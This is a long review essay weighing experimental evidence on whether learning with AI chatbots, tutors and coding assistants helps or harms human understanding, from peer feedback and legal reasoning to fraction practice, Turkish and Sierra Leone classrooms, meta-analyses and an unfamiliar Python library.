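Students do a small piece of teaching when they tell a classmate what is wrong with her work and how to improve it. Ali Darvishi and colleagues (2024) studied this in a randomized experiment with 1,625 students in ten university courses. For four weeks, software checked the comments students wrote on each other's work and prompted them to improve any that were too vague or too similar to their earlier ones. For the next four weeks, some students kept getting the prompts, some got a checklist for reviewing their own comments instead, and the rest got neither.

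Students who lost the AI prompts gave poorer feedback than those who kept them. The checklist narrowed this gap but did not close it. Students with both the checklist and the prompts did no better than those with the prompts alone. Darvishi and colleagues conclude that students had tended to rely on the AI rather than learn from it.

This is striking because the software never wrote the feedback. It only flagged comments that needed work, as a good tutor would, and students had to revise them. On most theories of learning, four weeks of this should have taught students to notice vague comments themselves. The simplest explanation is that they could, but no longer bothered because they had come to rely on the software. The partial success of the checklist fits this explanation, since a checklist reminds people to do something they already know how to do.

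Every student had the prompts at the start, so the experiment can't show whether the prompts made anyone worse at giving feedback than they would have been otherwise. It does show that students' good feedback with the prompts was a poor guide to how well they would do without them.

### Explaining code and teaching a class

Teachers have long asked students to explain their programs to check that they understand them. AI makes this check more useful, because a working program no longer shows that the student could have written it. But students can fail to explain their code for reasons other than AI. Before ChatGPT existed, Teemu Lehtinen and colleagues (2021) asked beginners about small programs they had just submitted, and about a third struggled to explain their own code. Any study of students who explain AI-assisted code therefore needs a comparison group that wrote its code by hand,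 or researchers could blame AI for difficulties that are common without it.

Teachers who prepare lessons with AI face the same problem with higher stakes, because they have to explain the material to people who will ask about it. In a 2024 trial for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, 259 science teachers in 68 schools planned lessons either with ChatGPT and a guide to using it or in their usual way. Those with ChatGPT spent 31% less time on planning, and a panel of teachers saw no noticeable difference in the quality of the materials. These results don't show whether the teachers saved time on formatting worksheets or on working out how to explain a topic such as photosynthesis. An experienced science teacher who has explained photosynthesis many times loses little by skipping that work once, but preparing the lesson may be how a trainee learns the subject well enough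 to teach it.

The most direct test of teaching is whether pupils learn. In a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, Rose Wang and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some tutors an AI assistant that suggested what to say next during live mathematics lessons. Pupils whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points among pupils of lower-rated tutors. The assistant also led tutors to ask more guiding questions and give away fewer answers.

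These tutors used the AI while they taught, so the gain reflects the tutor and the assistant together. Researchers could measure how much the tutors had learned from its suggestions by taking the assistant away from half of them after a few months and testing the pupils they taught next. The same approach would work for AI summaries. One group would learn a subject from an AI summary, and another would spend the same length of time learning it from the sources. Each person would then teach it, without notes or AI, to a beginner who could ask questions and would take a test afterward.

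## Do people understand a subject less when AI synthesizes the material for them?

Tests measure understanding more directly than advice does, because graders can mark an answer right or wrong. Experiments that use tests have had mixed results. Students with access to AI learned more in a trial at an American college and did better in another at a law school, but English pupils learned less with a chatbot than by taking notes. Comparisons of chatbots with web search have also had mixed results.

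### Thirty-five minutes on an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025, using three topics: blockchain (the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies), carbon capture and the gene-editing method CRISPR. All 211 students could use the web and an introductory article of about 1,300 words, and those allowed to use AI also had a ChatGPT account open on their screens. While studying, the students wrote an essay of about 500 words that had to go beyond summary. For one question, they had to compare capturing carbon dioxide from the open air with capturing it at the industrial plant that emits it, and explain where each method works best.

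Students knew they would have to show what they had learned, and each correct test answer earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. Before studying, they answered about 30% of the questions on their topic correctly. The group with access to AI led by 7.2 points (0.28 SD) right after studying and by 3.9 points (0.21 SD) on a longer, unannounced test a week later.

If access to AI made no difference, a gap as large as the first would turn up in about 2% of such experiments, and one as large as the second in about 7%. The immediate gain is therefore fairly secure. The later gain is likely, but 7% is above the conventional 5% limit. Contractor and Reyes estimate an immediate gain of 0.41 SD among the students who actually used AI.

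In the second session, students also wrote another essay on their topic, this time in 20 minutes and without AI or the web. Human graders and an AI model scored the essays. The group that had studied with AI scored 0.24 SD higher on overall quality, though this difference could be due to chance. Its largest lead was in the use of evidence and examples (0.35 SD). An unaided essay is better evidence of understanding than a few multiple-choice questions, because students have to recall the material and build an argument from it. But the essay results have changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, Contractor and Reyes reported that AI had hardly affected the quality of the first essay, which students wrote with access to AI. In the October 2026 version, the AI group scored 0.34 SD higher on that essay. The gain on the tests is more reliable because it appears in both versions.

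The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of AI synthesis. In the chat logs, 56% of the students with access to ChatGPT asked it to explain a concept, and only 16% asked it to summarize the reading. The article took about five minutes to read, so few of them needed a summary. The result suggests that a chatbot helps people who are also reading for themselves.

### When the AI writes the essay

To explain the gain, Contractor and Reyes built an economic model of a student who divides her effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. She learns from both, and writing also produces the essay, which is better the more she knows. She decides how hard to work by weighing the effort against what she will learn and how good the essay will be.

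In the model, she can use AI in two ways. She can use it as a tutor, asking about whatever she doesn't understand. She then learns more from the same amount of reading, so she reads more. She can also have AI write the essay. Her own work then no longer improves it, so she puts less effort into both reading and writing, and learns less.

Delegating an essay to AI also gives students less reason to ask it for explanations. A student who doesn't understand why CRISPR sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place can improve an essay she is writing by asking ChatGPT to explain. If ChatGPT has already written the essay, her only reasons to ask are curiosity and the coming test.

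In the model, the effect of AI on learning is the gain from tutoring minus these two losses from delegation. The average gain at Middlebury would mean tutoring outweighed delegation there. Students who care less about learning are more likely to delegate, so the same tool could leave a group with more of these students worse off.

The model also predicts that students who delegate will hand in good essays but lose their lead when they have to write alone. To check this, a research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the students who had used ChatGPT by how they used it. About 61% only worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, 9% only had it do the work for them, and 27% did both.

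The answer-seekers' first essays were 1.50 SD better than those of the group without AI, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were 0.14 SD worse. Their test scores went from 0.29 SD above that group's to 0.24 SD below. The explanation-seekers' first essays were only 0.09 SD better than those of the group without AI, but their test scores were 0.34 SD higher at first and 0.24 SD higher a week later.

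This fits the model well, but there were only seven answer-seekers. Their later test scores are compatible with a large loss, no effect or a moderate gain. Their essay quality fell too much to put down to chance, but some fall was inevitable, since ChatGPT had written much of the first essay and could not write the second. It is also unclear who belongs in the group, because an AI model that sorted the same logs counted 18 answer-seekers. The 20 students who had ChatGPT both explain and write scored highest on the immediate test, 0.58 SD above the group without AI. Evidently, people can still learn when AI writes some of the text, if they also ask it questions.

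### A prediction that failed at a law school

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, ran a trial that came closer to testing synthesis itself. They published it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper, describes the trial's tasks and quotes its instructions.

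About 100 second- and third-year law students played junior lawyers whose boss wanted a memo on an unfamiliar area of property law, restrictions that stay attached to a movable object when it changes hands. For example, the seller of a painting might forbid all later owners to export it. The students got five sources and up to 75 minutes. The boss told them to work out the elements of the rule, its exceptions and how they fit together, and not to "merely summarize the sources." One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to help write the memo, and the other worked without AI.

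Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources. Next they had up to an hour to apply the rule to a client's case, again without AI, though they could consult the memo they had written earlier. They had to find the strengths and weaknesses of the client's position, recommend arguments and answer the other side's.

Using AI did not reduce the students' comprehension, although the professors had predicted in a preregistered plan that it would. When the students had to apply the rule without AI, those who had used it earlier did better than those who had synthesized the sources themselves. The law school's own account, Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, says that AI also improved the first memos by 50 to 70%.

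Researchers who find the opposite of what they expected are less likely to have biased the experiment towards their result. But the application task wasn't a fully unaided test, because students in the AI group had a much better memo to consult. A student with a poor grasp of the rule could have taken its elements and exceptions from the memo and checked the client's facts against them. Students couldn't use the memo on the closed-book questions, but there were only six. With about 50 students in each group, a loss of less than about 0.4 SD would usually not have been statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that using AI for the synthesis did not badly damage understanding, but weaker evidence that it improved understanding.

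A commenter on *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, raised a different objection. The commenter argued that students without AI could not absorb the material when they had only 75 minutes to read the sources and write about them, and that nobody doubts reading with AI beats hurried reading without it. Schwarcz replied that the packet was only 12 pages and fewer than 5,000 words, and that the team had tested the time limit beforehand. Students could earn money by doing well, and those without AI took about 69 of the 75 minutes on average. He added that the professors had expected AI to do harm, so they had every reason to give the other group enough time. When asked how much of that time the students had spent reading, he said there was no way of knowing.

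Schwarcz takes the 69-minute average as a sign that the time limit was about right. But an average so close to the limit could also mean that many students were still working when time ran out. Contractor and Reyes assume that college students read 250 words a minute, and at that rate reading the packet once takes 20 minutes. Legal sources take longer, but students would still have a fair amount of time to write a memo of about 750 words, so the claim that they could not absorb the material seems too strong.

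A milder version of the objection is harder to answer. The AI group finished in about 61 minutes, and because Gemini could draft the memo, its members may have spent much more of that time reading. The benefit would then be real but would come from the extra reading, not the AI's synthesis.

In the last task, both groups had 20 minutes to revise their second memo with Gemini. Students with weak memos tended to improve them, while some with strong memos made them worse. Part of this would happen without AI, because some of the highest-graded memos were graded well the first time partly by luck. If the rest is a real effect of revising with AI, some of the students who understood the case best accepted changes they should have rejected.

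### Chatbots against notebooks and search engines

Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues got a less favourable result for AI in *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*. Over 400 students at seven English secondary schools studied two short history passages, as one of the researchers explains in Schools Week's *Note taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context*. They used a chatbot for one passage. For the other, some took notes and the rest both took notes and used the chatbot. The passages were about apartheid and the Cuban missile crisis, and the students had not been told there would be a test, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now. Three days later, they remembered and understood more of the passage on which they had taken notes, whether or not they had also used the chatbot.

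The difference was small. Contractor and Reyes put the benefit of adding note-taking to chatbot use at 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations. No group only read a passage, so the experiment can't show whether using the chatbot was worse than reading alone. Note-taking is a demanding comparison because it requires students to select what matters and often put it in their own words. The chatbot also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old when Contractor and Reyes's students used its successor.

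Comparisons with web search give mixed results. Contractor and Reyes summarise two trials in which chatbot users did better. In one, 110 medical students revised orthopaedics for a week, and those who used ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations (SD) higher on a long unaided exam than those who used ordinary internet resources. In the other, 70 dental students took a surprise exam after an assignment on radiation biology, and those who had used ChatGPT for the assignment scored 0.52 SD higher than those who had searched the literature.

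*Learning by Chatting?*, by contrast, reports lower test scores with ChatGPT than with Google. For eight days, participants spent at least ten minutes a day using one of the two to learn about nutrition and meal planning, and kept a diary of how they did it. On the final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 points out of 17 and the Google group 12.86. This gap of about half a standard deviation would matter a great deal if it were real, but only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group finished the study, and those who finished may not have been comparable across groups. The reported p-value of 0.069 also comes from a one-sided test, which only counts differences in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.14.

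The diaries suggest how a chatbot might get in the way of learning. One participant asked ChatGPT how much of each nutrient a balanced meal should have, and it responded with a meal plan and offered a grocery list. Another asked Google a similar question and found a dietitian's blog that gave the recommended share of calories from carbohydrates, protein and fat. The Google group recorded principles of this kind in 97% of their diary entries, compared with 66% for the ChatGPT group. Google users also checked what they had read against another source more often (19% of entries, compared with 3%).

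At the end, 57% of the ChatGPT group could interpret a nutrition label, compared with 95% of the Google group, although the groups had started about equal on this question. Some ChatGPT users complained that they had never seen a real label. The result is exploratory and comes from a handful of people, but that explanation is believable. People can follow a good meal plan without being able to judge another one, but they need that ability to supervise an AI's meal plans.

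Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) also expected chatbot users to do worse in their larger study, *Search or Chat?*, but they didn't. The study asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a familiar proposal, such as making students wear school uniforms. Participants then researched it with a search engine or a chatbot and listed arguments again. Chatbot users averaged 2.77 new arguments and searchers 2.58. Their reasoning was about equally good, at 2.82 and 2.85 on a scale from 0 to 4. But most people have already heard the arguments about school uniforms, so they had little to learn from either tool. The study was also too small to reliably detect anything less than a moderate difference.

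*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (Ma, Yue and Li, 2026) compared vocational students who had a chatbot, web search or both. The 96 students worked on a problem about an online shop's after-sales policy and then a similar one. On the second problem, students with only a chatbot averaged 77 points, those with only web search 82, and those with both 87. The group with both tools did significantly better than either of the others, but the difference between the chatbot and web search groups could be due to chance.

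These scores are weak evidence of what the students had learned, because the students kept their tools during the second problem. The scoring also favoured the groups with web access, since part of the grade was for source quality and students with only a chatbot could not open web pages. How students used the chatbot's answers is more informative. Although the researchers had told everyone to check their information, 44% of the chatbot-only group copied AI text into their answers, compared with 13% of those who had both tools. The chatbot-only group also trusted its tool the most.

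### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Self-ratings would not have shown the gain at Middlebury, and Melumad and Yun relied partly on self-ratings. But independent readers also preferred the advice of people who had searched the web, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the disagreement.

The difficulty of the material may matter more. AI did well with technical articles, unfamiliar law and medical subjects, and less well with gardening, diet and school uniforms. Cognitive load theory predicts roughly this, because a clear explanation helps most when the material would otherwise overwhelm the learner. When to plant tomatoes is easy to understand, so a person who looks it up may lose more by skipping the search than she gains from a clear answer. But this pattern comes from comparing a few studies that also differ in many other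 ways, and none of them varied difficulty alone.

The students at Middlebury and Minnesota could also earn money by doing well, whereas Melumad and Yun's participants got a flat fee. In Contractor and Reyes's model, rewarding knowledge gives students a reason to use AI as a tutor and not just as a writer. The difference in payment is probably part of why the results differ, but Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also paid a flat fee and found no loss from the chatbot.

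Generative learning theory suggests asking whether the learner still had to produce something. Kreijkes and colleagues tested this most directly and found that students who took notes while using a chatbot learned more than those who only used the chatbot. *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, a 2025 preprint reporting two experiments, may fit the same idea. It found no harm when people used AI for essays, but a large loss (1.3 SD) when they used it to format references, a task with strict rules that AI can carry out from start to finish.

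The Minnesota trial doesn't fit this explanation well. Under that explanation, writing the synthesis should teach the most, but students who had AI help with it did no worse on the closed-book questions. At Middlebury, too, students with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and they learned more. Students may learn less from drafting sentences than from working out what the sources say, which they can do without drafting every sentence themselves.

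The explanation with the most support is study time, which was about equal for both groups at Middlebury (33 minutes), while Melumad and Yun's summary readers stopped early. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI users who did their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. Those who took as long as students without AI scored just as well. (Fast finishers may differ from slow ones in other ways, so this is only suggestive.)

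Time on the task doesn't fully explain the results. The Minnesota students who used AI spent about eight minutes less on their first memo than the others and still did better afterwards. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's chatbot users spent eight minutes on their topic, compared with five and a half for the searchers. The extra time evidently went into reading the chatbot's long replies about school uniforms, and they gained almost nothing from it.

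In Contractor and Reyes's laboratory, studying without AI raised test scores by 1.02 SD, and studying with access to it raised them by about 1.30 SD. If people learn in proportion to the time they spend, a student with AI would need roughly 26 of the 33 minutes to learn as much as a student without it. She would need somewhat less time if students learn more in the first minutes than in the last. Contractor and Reyes warn that their laboratory offered students little else to do with the time they saved. If learning is proportional to time, a student at home who used AI to finish in half the time would learn about a third less than if she had studied for the full time without it.

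## What happens when people practise with AI and then work alone?

People learn to add fractions or solve equations mostly by doing exercises, and an AI that can explain an exercise can also do it for them. A student who copies the answer to an equation gets no practice, whereas one who has ChatGPT write her essay may still read about the topic. Accordingly, experiments on practice have found harm more consistently than studies of reading and synthesis have. Adults and teenagers who practised with an assistant that gave answers later did somewhat worse alone than people who had practised without one. Students whose assistant gave only hints did no worse, and some AI tutors have produced gains.

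### Fractions with and without GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems that progressed from single steps such as 5/6 − 1/3 to ones like (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right number. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

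The AI group solved 57% of these three problems, and the other group solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them (20%, compared with 11%).

Much of this gap may come from how the researchers chose whose results to count. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, because such people presumably couldn't do fractions at all. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still meet this threshold by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI (26%) but only 6 of the 191 with it (3%).

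Suppose the researchers should also have removed 26% of the AI group, another 44 people, and suppose those 44 got every test problem wrong. The rest of the AI group would then have averaged 75%, leaving no gap. This is an extreme assumption, but it means the first experiment can't establish harm by itself.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This time they removed about the same share of each group (12% and 13%). The group without AI also had a sidebar, which showed the solutions to the three easy problems and disappeared before the test. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the other group solved 77%, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations (SD).

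A gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the effect is probably real. But it is about a third as large as in the first experiment, and a gap of six percentage points on a three-problem test is less than a fifth of a problem. One of the three, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also among the practice problems. People who had worked it out themselves may have remembered it better than people who had copied the answer. That would be a real benefit of practice, but a less useful one than being able to solve new problems.

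### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. Most had asked it for answers.

| Group | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Access, mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Access, asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Access, reported not using it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

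These results don't establish that answers harm people while hints are harmless, because participants chose how to use the assistant and the groups may have differed from the start. Such differences can be large. People who reported not using the assistant scored 12 points above the group without access, though the AI can hardly have taught them anything. The answer-seekers scored 12 points below the group without access.

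All four groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start, but three one-step problems are a weak test of who can solve harder ones, or will bother to. The answer-seekers also scored 11 points lower on the test than on those easy problems, while the group without AI scored 1 point higher. This decline is harder to explain by differences in ability, but differences in motivation could still explain it, since someone who wants to finish quickly is likely to ask for answers and later to skip problems.

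### Less skill or less effort?

Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as wrong. Participants knew they would get the same pay however many problems they solved, so skipping was the quickest way to finish. In the second experiment, the AI group's solve rate on the test was 6 percentage points lower than the other group's, and its skip rate was 3 points higher. If the AI group would have solved all the extra problems it skipped, skipping accounts for half the gap in that experiment and about half in the other two. The rest comes from wrong answers, which could reflect less skill or less care.

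The third experiment suggests that effort matters a lot. 201 people answered multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts. In one pair, an analyst predicts that a bus lane will slow commuters down, and two economists argue that such delays are temporary. The AI group had GPT-5 for five questions, and then everyone answered three more alone. The AI group got 76% of these three right and the other group 89%, a gap of 0.42 SD. The AI group also skipped 8% of them, compared with 1% in the other group.

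Most of this gap is probably a difference in effort, because a few minutes of help or five practice questions can hardly change how well adults read. People who worked through the questions alone may also have learned a little about how to answer them, since the questions follow a formula.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers start to expect tasks to take seconds, so ordinary work feels slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed at losing the assistant. Both groups lost a sidebar in the second and third experiments, but losing an assistant that does the work is more annoying than losing a panel of tips.

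Everyone took the test immediately, so the effect might fade within an hour. A brief loss of effort would hardly matter to a student whose exam is next month, but it could matter a lot to someone who has to take over the moment an AI fails.

### A term of mathematics in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes four 90-minute sessions with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students did exercises, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exams counted towards their grades, which gave these students a better reason to try.

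The researchers randomly assigned about 50 classes to three groups. One group practised with only their books and notes. Another also had a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4. The third had a tutor that ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had supplied this tutor with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

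During practice, students with the chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students without AI averaged 28 points out of 100 in practice and 32 on the exam. The chatbot group scored 14 points higher in practice and 5 points lower on the exam, though the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. The tutor group scored 36 points higher in practice but almost the same on the exam. Its exam average was less than half a point lower, and a true gain or loss of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

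The chatbot's mistakes do not seem to explain why it harmed students. The researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 exercises ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had misled students, they should have done worst on the exam problems that matched the exercises where its reasoning was wrong. Its faulty reasoning lowered their scores on the exercises, but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems.

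Students more likely copied the chatbot's answers. Its arithmetic errors lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students who followed the working should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. The chat logs also suggest copying, since students with the chatbot most often just asked for the answer.

If copying is the main problem, a more accurate model won't solve it. The GPT-5 assistant in Liu and colleagues' experiments had the correct solutions, and people who practised with it still did worse when they worked alone. A more accurate model may even make copying more attractive, because students who copy would lose fewer marks.

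The students misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with the chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with the tutor thought they had done better. They could not have relied on these impressions to choose between the tools.

The tutor both had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, so the experiment can't show which of these features prevented the harm. Students also took the exam right after practising, so it didn't measure what they remembered later.

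### Forty-five days later

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, tested students after a much longer delay. At a Brazilian university, 120 business students had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and the other half had to work without AI. About 45 days later, 85 of the 120 took a surprise test. The ChatGPT users got 57.5% of the questions right and the others 68.5%, a gap of 0.68 SD.

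This is a large loss, but it is hard to see how preparing the talks with ChatGPT could have caused all of it. Each student prepared only one topic, while the 20 questions covered all the topics evenly. With ten topics, for example, only two questions would be about a student's own topic. A student who forgot everything about it would lose at most two questions, but the groups differed by 2.2. Part of the gap probably comes from topics that students had only heard about in classmates' talks, or from what they already knew. Barcaui asked students at the start about their experience with AI, but does not report testing their knowledge of the topics.

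The ChatGPT users also reported studying for 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap shrank from 11 points to 6.5. If the students reported their hours accurately, study time explains about 40% of the difference. Time also explained part of the loss in the results on reading.

The ChatGPT users may have forgotten faster, as Barcaui argues, or they may have learned less in the first place and then forgotten at the same rate as the other group. Nobody took a test right after the talks, so we can't tell which happened. Barcaui's curves illustrating faster forgetting start both groups at 100%, which is an assumption.

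### Word problems before and after ChatGPT

In all these experiments, researchers decided who could use AI and when. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* instead examines what students chose to do themselves. It uses ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform for American schools and colleges.

The study compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot and answer within seconds, with graph problems in ALEKS, which are harder to give to a chatbot because students have to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. If students had just become hastier, or the platform had changed, times on both kinds of problem should have changed together.

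In the almost three years after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. There was no detectable change among fifth-graders, who are about ten years old and probably have less freedom to use AI. On a test that colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses, students who took it unsupervised sped up on word problems, but supervised students did not.

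To see whether students had learned less, the researchers used 6,698 answers from supervised placement tests that students took after a period of preparation. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so students who would otherwise have got 60% of the questions right would get about 53%. The true fall in the odds could be as small as 2% or as large as 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same students from 60% to about 74%.

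The researchers argue that only AI use predicts this reversal, but the two changes could have different causes. Students who can use AI during an unsupervised test will score higher whatever they know, so the rise in those scores doesn't explain why supervised scores fell. If pandemic school closures had made students weaker readers, for example, that would also have hurt their scores on word problems more than on graph problems. However, scores on the two kinds of problem had moved roughly in parallel before ChatGPT's release, which is some evidence against this explanation.

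The researchers also never observed anyone using AI, and they measured study time and tested knowledge in different groups of students. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The records are good evidence that many students now use AI to do their exercises when unsupervised, but weaker evidence of how much learning they lose as a result.

### AI tutors in real courses

An AI tutor can benefit students if they use it to learn something they would otherwise not have understood. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. The students learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in class, where they worked on problems in groups with help from instructors. The tutor guided students one step at a time through solutions written by the course staff. Tests right after the lessons showed that students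 learned about twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time.

This result is impressive because the comparison was with good teaching. Kestin had also worked on Deslauriers's earlier study, in which students learned more from group work than from a polished lecture. But the experiment covered only two lessons at a very selective university, and didn't test what students remembered weeks later. Students also worked at their own pace with the tutor, while the class had to keep together, which may account for part of the gain.

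Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a longer trial, with 1,763 students in 48 classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes used a tutoring mode of Gemini in about half their mathematics lessons. An outside firm wrote the tests and ran them before and after the trial. Students presumably took the tests without Gemini, since the classes that hadn't used it took the same ones. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD more than the others, although the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.49 SD.

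Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of ordinary progress. That is less impressive than it sounds, because Google assumes that students in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a year. Stronger students benefited more. Google estimates that students who started one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while those who started one SD below it gained about 0.06 SD.

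The trial tested a way of teaching that included Gemini. Teachers set the goals and wrote starting questions. Students worked in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes, and then discussed the material as a class. They mainly wanted answers in only 5% of conversations, whereas 61% of the AI group in Liu and colleagues' second experiment mainly asked for them. Gemini's tutoring mode gave direct solutions in about 2% of its messages. The teachers, the tablets and the work in pairs may all have contributed to the gain, and the trial can't separate their effects.

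In Sierra Leone, about 69% of students in the Gemini classes used the tutor for at least the 12 hours the researchers requested, while Google notes that voluntary use of new educational tools often stays around 5%. Teachers had made Gemini part of the lesson, which probably explains much of the difference. An optional tutor for use at home might therefore help far fewer students.

### Why the average study looks better

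Meta-analyses of AI in education mostly report gains, often large ones. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 randomized trials with students of medicine, nursing and related subjects. In the 12 trials that tested the effect of AI learning aids such as chatbots on theoretical knowledge, students with the aids scored on average 0.53 SD higher than students given standard teaching. This gain is more than twice the size of the loss in Liu and colleagues' corrected experiment.

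Lai and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as very low. Most of the 66 trials had a high risk of bias, mainly because researchers assigned students to groups in flawed ways and people knew who was using AI. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in another course.

Small trials can inflate an average too. The 12 trials had 955 participants in total, or about 40 per group in a typical trial. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.45 SD to be statistically significant. If researchers and journals tend to publish only significant results, the published trials will show large gains even if the typical gain is small. This is a general problem with small studies, and it could inflate estimates of harm as well.

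Whatever else the AI group gets may matter as much. A teacher who tries out a chatbot often also designs new exercises or gives students extra attention, and the students may work harder because the tool is new. In Lai and colleagues' review, AI learning aids raised satisfaction by 0.93 SD and confidence by 0.91 SD, considerably more than they raised knowledge. A meta-analysis will therefore show a larger benefit if it counts such ratings as learning outcomes than if it counts only tests.

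The most serious problem is that in many of the studies it is unclear whether students could use AI during the test. Fewer than one in five of the studies behind Deng and colleagues' large estimate definitely tested students without AI. In Maier and colleagues' review of programming courses, the gain disappeared when students took the exam without AI.

Pooled results are even less useful for judging how long learning lasts. Lai and colleagues included tests given at any interval after learning and grouped results by type of AI and outcome, so their average doesn't show whether the gain lasted a month.

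*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another recent meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between short and long interventions or between different ways of measuring learning. This doesn't answer the objection, because a long course can still end with a test on the last day, and an exam can measure knowledge well in one study and allow ChatGPT in another. The meta-analysis also found that students gained no more from GPT-4 than from the weaker GPT-3.5. If that is right, how students use a model may matter more than how capable it is.

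Microsoft sells AI to schools, but its review of classroom studies, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), reaches more cautious conclusions than the averages suggest. It warns that students can come to depend on chatbots and remember less, and that general-purpose tools can harm critical thinking when students use them without guidance. The unaided exams in Turkey support the warning about unguided use. Two assistants built on the same model also had different effects on students at the same school there, which makes an average over all AI tools hard to interpret.

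## Do software developers keep the understanding needed to check AI-written code?

Software developers mostly learn new tools while getting something else done, so they may learn little if an AI assistant does the work. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that this happens, one with a chat assistant and one with an agent that edits the code. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, and some of their staff say they hardly read it any more. Neither experiment directly tested whether developers who work this way can find the faults in an AI's code.

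### An hour with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people, most of them professional or freelance programmers, who used Python every week but had never used Trio. This Python library is for asynchronous programming, in which a program starts one job, such as fetching a record from a website, and does others while it waits. The researchers randomly gave half the participants a chat assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone could search the web and got a short introduction to the parts of Trio they needed.

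Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran, then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. They knew a quiz would follow, but were told to work as fast as they could.

The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and nobody could use AI for it. Shen and Tamkin chose the questions with supervision in mind. People had to find faults in code, work out what code does, and answer questions about the ideas behind Trio, such as what happens to a task when one that it started fails. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because a developer who forgets some syntax can look it up in seconds.

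The AI group averaged 50%, and the group without AI averaged about 65%. Anthropic's summary of the study gives 67% for the group without AI, and the paper gives the gap as 17%. But a chart in the summary shows about 65%, and the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 of 27 points, which is 15%. The gap is 0.74 SD, which puts the average developer without AI ahead of about 77% of those with it. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. With 26 people in each group, though, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 points.

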